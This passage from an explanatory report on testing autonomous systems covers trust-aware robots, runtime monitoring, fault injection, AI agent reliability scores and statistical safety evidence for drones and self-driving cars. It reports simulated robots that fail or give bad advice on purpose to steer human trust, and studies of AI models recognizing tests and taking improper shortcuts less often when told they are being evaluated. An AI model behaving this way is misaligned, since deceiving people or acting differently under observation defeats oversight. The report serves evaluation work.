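| Bottle | 65% | 71% | 52% |
| Can | 40% | 80% | 67% |
| Glass | 14% | 86% | 86% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. The robot multiplies its earlier belief in each trust level by the probability of the person's action at that level, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For the glass, this gives 0.86 ÷ (0.86 + 0.14) = 86%. Letting the robot take a bottle reveals almost nothing about trust, because even someone who distrusts the robot risks nothing by allowing it.

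The robot then adjusts its belief for the outcome, since seeing a success or failure changes trust. The model predicts the new trust level as

new trust = a × old trust + b + random variation,

where a and b depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, failed or gave way to the person. After that, the robot chooses its next action by looking ahead to the total score it can expect, including the effects on trust.

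Chen and colleagues estimated the model's parameters using data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot, decided whether to step in, and answered four questions about their trust after each object. A model in which trust affected people's decisions fitted the data slightly better than one that ignored trust. But it also had more parameters, which usually improves the fit, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that trust affected the decisions.

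The main experiments compared a robot that used the trust model with one that ignored trust. The table held three bottles, a can and a glass, and neither robot dropped anything. The robot that ignored trust reached for the glass first, because it was worth the most. The trust-aware robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last.

| Experiment | Participants | Reduction in interventions on the can | Reduction in interventions on the glass |
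|---|---|---|---|
| Online videos | 201 | 54% | 31% |
| Real robot | 20 | 100% | 71% |

The trust-aware robot's teams also scored significantly higher in both experiments, but average reported trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones, so the robot that ignored trust gained more trust when people let it move the glass or can at the start. The results are good evidence that the order of actions affects interventions, but the experiments did not test how accurately the robot estimated each person's trust.

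In a later simulation, the robot had a 90% chance of dropping the glass and could also fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, the robot inferred that their trust was too high and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that they would step in when it reached for the glass. If they stepped in at the can, it skipped the deliberate failures. This strategy scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a strategy that maximized trust. For measuring trust alone, the can is the useful part, because the person's response to it reveals more than their response to a bottle, and dropping the can is less serious than dropping the glass.

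These inferences depend on the assumed link between trust and behaviour. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a robot that advised a person whether to wear protective gear. When the robot was programmed to expect people with low trust to do the opposite of what it advised, it sometimes gave bad advice on purpose and kept their trust low. Adding a reward for gaining trust largely corrected this. A robot programmed to expect people to ignore its advice had no such incentive to mislead them. Testers should therefore check the assumed link against people's actual choices before letting a system act on its trust estimates.

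### What probes disturb

Operators who know about planted errors may look for them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people are less likely to find a target when it appears in 2% of images than in 50%. Planting errors makes them more common, so it can raise the detection rate that the tester wants to measure, and operators would probably catch fewer errors if the planting stopped. Airports welcome the higher detection rate, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* suggests that the frequent feedback may also motivate screeners.

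Operators can also learn to recognize the test material. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether detection rates had risen because screeners became more skilled or because they had seen the same images before. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Testers can also vary the errors, place them at random, and try different planting rates to see how much the rate affects detection.

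Immediate feedback can also mislead screeners who mostly encounter planted threats. When the software reports that there was no test image, they may assume that the bag is safe, even though it could contain a real threat. Covert tests with real items help remind screeners of that possibility.

A staged failure can lower the trust that testers are trying to measure. Suppose a drone fails in one landing out of 100, and testers stage failures in another two. A supervisor who can't tell the staged failures from the real one sees three failures in 100 landings, and would be right to trust the drone less. In Chen and colleagues' data, a failure also reduced trust more when trust had been high, so a staged failure most reduces the trust of the operators whom testers most want to check for overtrust.

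Telling operators immediately that a failure was staged should limit the damage to their trust, but it also teaches them to expect more staged failures. In a short trial, it is better to stage failures at the end and explain them afterwards. In a longer trial, testers can stage failures for only some operators, chosen at random, and later compare how much the two groups trust the system.

Deceiving people about a probe can also affect later measurements. Schultze and colleagues told students that the advice they received came from an earlier participant, when a computer had calculated it from each student's own estimate. This let the researchers control precisely how far the advice was from the estimate, but people who discover such a trick may doubt what researchers tell them next time. Schniter and colleagues warn that deception is common in research on people and robots and may make the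 responses unreliable.

Operators can agree to probes without knowing when they will happen. The airport's screeners knew that the software tested them, but not which bags it would use. A drone company could tell supervisors that some landings over the next six months will contain test errors, who will see the results, and whether poor results could affect their jobs. Supervisors should be able to ask questions and refuse without penalty, but this may be difficult if their manager runs the test.

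Safety limits what testers can stage during real work. They can show a false landing spot on the supervisor's screen while the drone keeps the correct one, but they should not send a drone toward a crowd to see whether the supervisor reacts. Even a correct response to a test can be dangerous. For example, a supervisor who notices the false landing spot may order an emergency climb near power lines. The software should therefore intercept the command and reveal the test before the drone moves, without blocking a response to a real hazard that appears at the same moment. If testers can't guarantee that, they should use a simulator.

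## Watching and testing the system itself

Evaluators have to watch the system at work or test it in situations they have set up, because even a good measure of an operator's trust does not show whether the system deserves that trust.

Testing before release is rarely enough. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama et al., 2023) reports the argument that complex systems can meet too many combinations of conditions to check them all in advance. A system that keeps learning may also come to differ from the version that testers approved. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin et al., 2026) therefore calls for checks throughout a system's life. It also counts "assessability", or how well people can check the system and justify their confidence in it, as half of trustworthiness. On this view, a drone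 that keeps a good log is more trustworthy than one that lands equally well but keeps no log.

### Runtime monitoring

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system's behaviour while the system is running. The simplest kind checks it against fixed rules. A drone's monitor might record each time the drone flies below a minimum height or enters closed airspace. For each rule, the analyst then divides the number of violations by the number of flights on which the drone could have broken it.

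Violations matter even when the task ends well. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe an airline's AI agent that changes a booking without verifying the caller's identity. The caller is the real customer, so nobody is harmed, but a stranger who guessed a booking number could get the booking changed too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole course of a task, not only its result. It also notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so a log should record how serious each violation was.

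"Fly considerately" is harder to turn into a rule than "stay three metres from people". Chance and colleagues list how a monitor can tell correct behaviour from incorrect as an unsolved problem in runtime checking. Some developers use a second AI model as the monitor. Rabanser and colleagues point out that such a monitor has the same weaknesses as the system it supervises, while fixed rules can offer guarantees but miss new kinds of failure. Using both makes sense because they are less likely to fail on the same event.

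### Near misses and time to collision

In a near miss, the system comes within a preset margin of failure but does not fail. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose a drone has a near miss on one landing in 100 and a collision on one in 10,000. At 400 landings a month, an analyst can expect four near misses in the first month but only one collision in about two years.

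Time to collision is a common measure of the margin:

time to collision = distance to the obstacle ÷ closing speed.

A drone 12 metres from a crane and approaching it at 4 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. The calculation assumes a constant speed and gives no value unless the distance is shrinking. Analysts usually take the smallest value in each encounter and count how many of these fall below a threshold.

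The same time to collision can be safe at one speed and dangerous at another. Suppose the drone takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate).

At 4 metres per second, the drone needs 2 + 4 = 6 metres to stop, which leaves 6 metres to spare. At 12 metres per second and a distance of 36 metres, the time to collision is again 3 seconds, but the drone needs 6 + 36 = 42 metres and hits the crane. The threshold should therefore depend on speed.

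Near misses are a good substitute for accidents only if the two have similar causes. A drone that flies precisely but close to walls may have many near misses and few accidents. A drone that can't detect thin cables may record no near misses, because its own sensors supply the distances. A separate sensor, such as a camera at the landing site, would help record near misses that the drone doesn't detect.

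### Flags for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also compare current conditions with those in which the system was tested. If the wind during tested landings averaged 5 metres per second with a standard deviation of 2, a wind of 14 metres per second is 4.5 standard deviations above the average, and the monitor should flag it. Checking each reading separately misses unusual combinations, such as snow at dusk, when testers may have covered snow and dusk but never both together. Better methods measure how far the readings as a whole are from any tested conditions.

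A flag means that the test results may not apply, which is different from predicting a failure. The right threshold depends on how much each flag disrupts the flight. Suppose one landing in 200 fails, and the monitor flags 80% of the landings that would fail and 5% of the rest. In 2,000 landings, it flags 8 of the 10 landings that would fail and about 100 safe ones, so only about 7% of flags come before a failure. That is acceptable if each flag makes the drone hover for a few seconds, but probably not if it cancels the delivery.

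### Running a new version in parallel

Before a new version takes over, developers can run it alongside the current one without giving it control. Engineers often call this shadow mode. Both versions receive the same sensor data, the current version flies the drone, and the log records what the new one would have done.

Reviewers can then concentrate on the cases where the versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 60 landings out of 2,000, reviewers have to examine those 60 to learn which version was right. They should also examine a random sample of the other 1,940, because two versions built from the same data may make the same mistakes.

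Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the new version had been in control. If the new version would have turned left and the current version turns the drone right, everything after that point follows from the right turn. The new version never has to recover from its own errors, so a small mistake that would have led to a crash appears in the log only as a brief difference between the two versions' choices.

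Researchers use a similar method for AI agents, removing the last reply from a real conversation and having a new model write another. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that even after they replaced the last nine messages, the choice of original model affected how much the conversation looked like real use.

### Scenario tests and fault injection

In a scenario test, testers put the system in a chosen situation and compare the result with a standard set beforehand. For example, they might roll a ball onto a drone's landing spot and require the drone to stop descending within a second.

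The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as conditions are added. Six conditions, such as wind, light and slope, with five settings each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Testers can cover every pair of settings from different conditions in 25 well-chosen runs. This should reveal a failure that always occurs when two particular settings coincide, but it may miss one that occurs only when three coincide.

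In fault injection, testers break something on purpose and watch how the system copes. They might cut a drone's satellite positioning, freeze its camera image or delay its commands. Rabanser and colleagues did this to AI agents by making the agents' software tools time out, return errors or refuse connections. Their measure is

fault robustness = success rate with faults ÷ success rate without faults,

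with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

Most agents in the study scored close to 1, but the test may have been easier than it sounds. The software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried each failed call up to three times before returning an error to the agent, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent would see an error on only about 2% of its calls. Reports of fault tests should state how many faults reached the system.

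### Repeated runs of one task

A single success shows that a system can do a task, but not that it will do it again. If a system succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the probability that it succeeds eight times in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

A drone with this success rate would complete a round of eight deliveries without a failure 43% of the time. It would need to succeed on about 98.7% of deliveries to complete 90% of its rounds without a failure.

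The calculation changes if the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose a second system always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. It also has a 90% success rate, but on a randomly chosen task it has a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Operators can learn to do the tenth task themselves, whereas they can't predict which of the first system's runs will fail.

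Running each task once can't distinguish these systems. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of successful runs on a task. If the first system's chance of success is 90% on every task, its consistency with many runs is 0.64. The second system scores 1. Always failing also counts as perfectly consistent, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

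According to the study's website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier formula gave a task a consistency score of zero unless every run had the same result. Consistency figures from the first version of the paper are therefore too low. The new formula gives scores that are slightly too high when there are few runs. A task on which the system succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because the results sometimes agree by chance.

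Repeated runs need identical conditions, so testing a drone this way usually requires a simulator. AI agents can give different results even in identical conditions. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it, but small rounding differences and changes in server load can still alter a model's output.

### Small changes to the input

Testers can also change the input in ways that should make no difference. They might move a drone's landing marker by a few centimetres, or ask an AI agent to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The robustness score is again the success rate with the changes divided by the rate without them. The changes must not alter the correct answer, or a lower success rate may reflect a harder task.

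Rabanser and colleagues used an AI model to write five new versions of each instruction, with the typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences that real users produce. In separate runs, they changed the format of the data, for example by renaming fields and writing "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

### Reliability scores for AI agents

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. It used two sets of tasks. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and succeeds if the booking database ends up correct. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning.

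The tracker has a page for each model, such as *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. That page and those for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku give these scores:

| Model and release date | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Robustness to faults | Robustness to new data formats | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
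| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The success rate nearly quadrupled from the first model to the last, while consistency hardly changed. Claude 3 Haiku is fairly consistent mainly because it usually fails.

Even the small differences in consistency may be due to chance. The paper describes five runs per task, but these scores fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks. For example, 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. If there were three runs per task, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five.

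The kind of task makes a larger difference. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 62.8% of runs, with an outcome consistency of 0.60 and a robustness to rewording of 0.91. Someone who had seen only its airline scores would overestimate how consistently it does research.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. The evidence supports this, but part of the gap comes from the formulas used to score reliability. Robustness to faults was already near its maximum, so it had little room to rise. Consistency can fall as a system improves. If a model's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score drops from 0.64 to 0. The study also predates newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

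After every task, each agent also rated how confident it was that it had succeeded. If these ratings were informative, a monitor could use them to send doubtful cases to a person. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 gave a successful run a higher rating than a failed one in 72% of comparisons, compared with 57% for GPT-5.2 and 41% for Claude 3 Haiku. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5's ratings could help a person decide which cases to check first, but the rest would still need checking because too many failures would have high ratings.

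### How the choice of scenarios limits a test

A pass rate depends on which scenarios the testers chose and in what proportions. Suppose a drone passes 98% of calm scenarios and 70% of gusty ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a pass rate of 84%. If 95% of real landings are in calm air and the rest are in gusts, the expected rate in service is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%.

Testers can make this correction only for scenarios they tested. The Patriot's tests included few friendly aircraft, though many later flew over Iraq, and reweighting the results could not have made up for the missing cases. Flags for unfamiliar inputs help by showing how often the system meets conditions outside the tests.

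Errors in the test can also distort the result. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the marking key. In the GAIA test software, a missing component made agents fail every task that used a certain type of spreadsheet. Other faults made the test too easy, because agents could open a file that contained the answers, and some went straight to websites that had published them. The team fixed these problems for the final version.

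The team also found that some file paths contained the benchmark's name, which could tell an agent that it was taking a test.

### When a system recognizes a test

A test is weaker evidence if the system behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose an AI agent breaks a safety rule on 10% of ordinary runs but on only 1% of runs that it recognizes as tests, and that it recognizes 80% of tests. Testers will observe a violation rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. Repeating the same test would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the 10% rate on ordinary runs.

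Current AI models are fairly good at recognizing tests. Li and colleagues showed 12 models records of 413 test runs and 333 real interactions and asked which were which. Given one test and one real interaction, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differs between test prompts and real ones. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within months, Chinese models went from almost never showing signs of recognizing tests to nearly matching American ones.

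Models that can recognize a test when asked do not necessarily act on that knowledge without prompting. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated.

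*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in similar real situations. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions changed its success rate in opposite directions. This suggests that what a model thinks a test is for can matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

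A small experiment with newer models points the same way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task that tempted them to take an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the instructions said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line may have had an effect because it hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

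Developers do not always publish how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, which is the figure testers need most. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the records from an automated audit, Anthropic's reviewers linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, the report gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

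Testers can remove obvious clues that a system is being tested, base scenarios on real records and compare test results with results from closely matched real tasks. OpenAI has begun to track that comparison. Until testers know how much and in which direction a given system's behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use, good behaviour in an easily recognized test should count for less than the same behaviour in ordinary use.

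### Which measures can run in service

| Measure | Before release | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations, near misses and unfamiliar inputs | In trials and simulators | Continuously |
| Parallel running | On recorded data | Alongside the version in control |
| Scenario tests | In simulators and on test ranges | Only harmless scenarios |
| Fault injection | For all faults, with dangerous ones in a simulator | Only with a working backup and a way to stop |
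| Repeated runs and small input changes | On every important task | On a copy of the system, using recorded tasks |

To see whether a system's results vary, testers can copy a real task's starting conditions into a simulator and run the task there. They should not repeat the real task for this purpose, since a second refund or delivery has consequences. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating such tests at regular intervals, because the tools and data around an agent can change even if the agent does not.

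## Using the record of past performance

Tests can stage rare situations, but few last long enough to show how often a system fails in ordinary use. A record of past performance may cover thousands of landings or millions of miles. However, the analyst cannot go back and collect data that was never logged, so the quality of the log limits what anyone can learn from it.

### What a usable record holds

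| Field | What to log | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Every task, hour or mile in which a failure could have occurred | Nobody can turn the number of failures into a rate |
| Outcomes | Successes, and failures by type | False alarms and missed hazards look the same |
| Severity | Damage and injuries, on a fixed scale | A scratched rotor counts as much as an injured person |
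| Operating conditions | Place, weather, time and kind of task | An easy month looks like an improvement |
| System version | Software and hardware in use | Results from different versions run together |
| Human interventions | Who took over, when, and what the system was about to do | Rescues look like successes |

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a log for a safety monitor in a self-driving car. At each step, the monitor either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. The log records the monitor's version, its inputs, the driving conditions and its decision, and an analyst later works out what the right decision was. If the monitor allowed the movement, what happened next usually shows whether that was right. If it intervened, the analyst has to work out what would have happened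 without the intervention, because a safe stop does not show that stopping was necessary.

Salako and Muhammad invent an example in which a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. A coarser log would record only that there were four errors, a rate of 0.008%. But if 100 of the decisions involved a real hazard, the monitor missed 2% of hazards. Salako and Muhammad show mathematically that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an analyst tries to be cautious.

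Failures and exposure also need matching units. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, illustrates this with national figures for 2022. Police reported about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A taxi company counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so the second figure is the fair comparison. A company with an average record would look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers if it were compared with the first figure.

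### Estimating a success rate

A drone that lands safely 48 times in 50 has succeeded 96% of the time, but its long-run success rate could be higher or lower. Bayesian inference expresses this uncertainty as a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what they believed before seeing the record, and updates it with the results.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the updated distribution is

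Beta(s + 1, f + 1), with mean (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2).

For the drone, this is Beta(49, 3), with a mean of 49 ÷ 52 = 0.942. The mean is below 96% because a uniform prior is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the record. With 4,800 successes and 200 failures, the mean would be 0.960 and the prior would hardly matter.

The middle 95% of Beta(49, 3) runs from 0.865 to 0.988, so the record is consistent with failure rates from about one in seven landings to one in 80. Although the drone has succeeded in 96% of its landings so far, the probability that its underlying success rate exceeds 95% is only 47%. A regulator who requires 95% should therefore want more landings.

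As with a supervisor's intervention rate, the true uncertainty is larger if the landings are not independent, for example because failures cluster on windy days.

### When nothing has failed

A spotless record does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability p on each task, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

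(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 300 landings without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a drone's failure rate is about 1%, because a drone with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of landing 300 times without failing. One failure in n landings raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, and two raise it to about 6.3 ÷ n.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, its developer needs

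n = ln(1 − 0.95) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could match the human injury rate of 77 per 100 million miles in two months, if it injured nobody.

The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that a car is 20% safer than human drivers.

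*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that studies like Kalra and Paddock's use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which they derived without a normal distribution. It also makes little difference to the two larger figures, since each assumes nearly 100 deaths.

### Using prior evidence without assuming too much

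Developers usually know something about a car before it drives on public roads, and Bayesian inference can use that knowledge. But when failures are rare or absent, the result depends heavily on the prior. Even a uniform prior on the probability of a death in each mile is a strong assumption, because it implies a 50% chance that the car will kill someone in more than half of the miles it drives.

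Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) work through an example with self-driving cars. The developer aims for a death rate of ε, 100 times lower than the human rate p, and the assessor believes with probability θ that the car has achieved this. The goal is to prove that the car's death rate is no higher than p.

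If nobody has died, the worst prior places probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. That second group of cars is barely bad enough to make the claim false, so its members are the hardest to expose by driving. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε).

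An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets its goal needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. A uniform prior gives almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million.

The method is conservative about everything except θ, so the 90% needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from evidence about a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods and check how often similar subsystems, verified in the same way, turned out to be sound. An assessor without such evidence has no good reason to start at 90%.

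With the same 90% starting belief, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under the worst prior, a car that meets its goal would now cause only one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues consider possible. A death would be so unlikely from such a car that it is strong evidence that the goal has not been met. This may be more caution than most assessors want, and a higher minimum rate would reduce the required mileage.

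### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
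|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat Waymo's crashes as a Poisson count, the standard model for rare events, and assume the human rate is known exactly. Waymo's own intervals also allow for chance in the human figures, but this makes little difference because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities.

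Even the pessimistic end of each interval is far below the human rate, so luck cannot explain the difference, but an unfair benchmark could. Waymo bases its benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For the last row of the table, it also raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 such crashes, and the reduction would still be 74%.

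The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo tested the effect of newer cars but did not separate sober drivers from drunk ones. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the newer cars made little difference. Waymo also cannot adjust the benchmark for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

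Another objection is that the figures leave out some incidents. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, a news report from 2026, describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such delays rarely appear in the federal crash reports that Waymo uses. Those reports have also changed over time, as new federal reporting rules took effect in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025).

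The reduction also varied by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A city with more rear-end crashes would therefore probably see a smaller benefit.

Waymo's total mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it does not settle the question of deaths. That figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately. The company says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on streets in these cities. It is much weaker evidence about freeways, snow or future software, because the miles were driven on surface streets in cities with little snow, using many software versions.

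### What California's disengagement reports can show

For more than a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) announced the figures for December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* lists three of the companies:

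| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, treats the figures as evidence that Nuro's cars are not ready for passengers. By the same reasoning, Zoox's cars would be three times as good as Waymo's. The Department of Motor Vehicles warns that it did not design the reports to compare companies, which may test on different roads and give their drivers different instructions. The reports also leave out simulations, testing in other states and all driving under the permits that companies need for commercial service.

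The larger problem is that a disengagement depends on both the car and the person supervising it. Zhao and colleagues point out that a driver who lacks confidence in the car may take over when it would have handled the situation safely, while a trusting driver may miss a hazard that, by luck, causes no harm. As cars improve, drivers may also pay less attention and become slower to step in, so the disengagement rate could fall faster than the danger. A company could also lower its rate by telling its drivers to intervene less.

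Disengagement records are still useful to the company that collects them. Engineers can study each disengagement as a possible near miss, and can use the trend to plan further testing if the routes and drivers' instructions stay much the same. For outsiders, Nuro's drop from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025 is a reason to ask whether the software, the routes or the drivers' instructions changed.

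A disengagement report can't show how well a car drives if there are no test miles to report. EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation which found that Tesla had logged no autonomous test miles on California's public roads for six years in a row.

California has now dropped the measure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules adopted in April 2026, under which companies will instead report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. A takeover will count only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from doing its part of the driving. These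 measures depend less on how nervous the driver is, though somebody still has to decide what counts as a malfunction.

### When a record stops applying

A record describes the version of the system that produced it, so an update can make it out of date. Suppose a drone completes 10,000 landings without a failure, receives new software, and then completes another 30 without a failure. The old version's failure rate is probably below 0.03%, but the 30 new landings show only that the new version's rate is probably below about 10%. A long history of improvement doesn't remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues note that the failure rate can fall over many updates even if some of them make things worse, and safety today depends on the most recent update.

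A past record is also a weaker guide to performance in new conditions, even if the software stays the same. A drone with an excellent summer record may never have flown in icy conditions. If the log includes operating conditions, the analyst can at least see which ones the record doesn't cover.

Selective reporting makes a system look better than it is. Suppose a drone succeeds on 90% of landings, and its vendor runs ten trials of 50 landings each. The chance that at least one trial has 48 or more successes is about 69%. A buyer who sees only that trial would estimate a success rate of 94% or higher. Buyers should ask for every trial, including those that the vendor stopped early, and preferably for a list of planned trials that the vendor drew up before the first one began.

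Human rescues can also inflate a success rate. Suppose 990 of a drone's 1,000 landings ended safely, but the supervisor took over during 40 of those safe landings. The drone alone would have succeeded 99% of the time if none of the takeovers were necessary, and 95% if all of them were. Replaying the 40 landings in a simulator helps estimate how many were necessary. If 25 were, the drone's unaided success rate is 96.5%.

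The right figure depends on the decision. The 99% describes the drone and its supervisor together, so it is right if the same supervisor will keep watching the same number of drones. It is too high if the company plans to have each supervisor watch twice as many. Waymo's crash rates also describe the cars and their remote staff together, because the cars can signal remote staff for help in unusual situations.

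### Giving old evidence less weight

When a system changes only a little, its earlier record is still useful evidence, but giving old results the same weight as new ones can hide a decline in performance. A compromise is to multiply the old numbers of successes and failures by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding them to the new ones.

Suppose a drone's old software had 990 safe landings and 10 failures, and its new software has 48 and 2. With a uniform prior, the estimates are:

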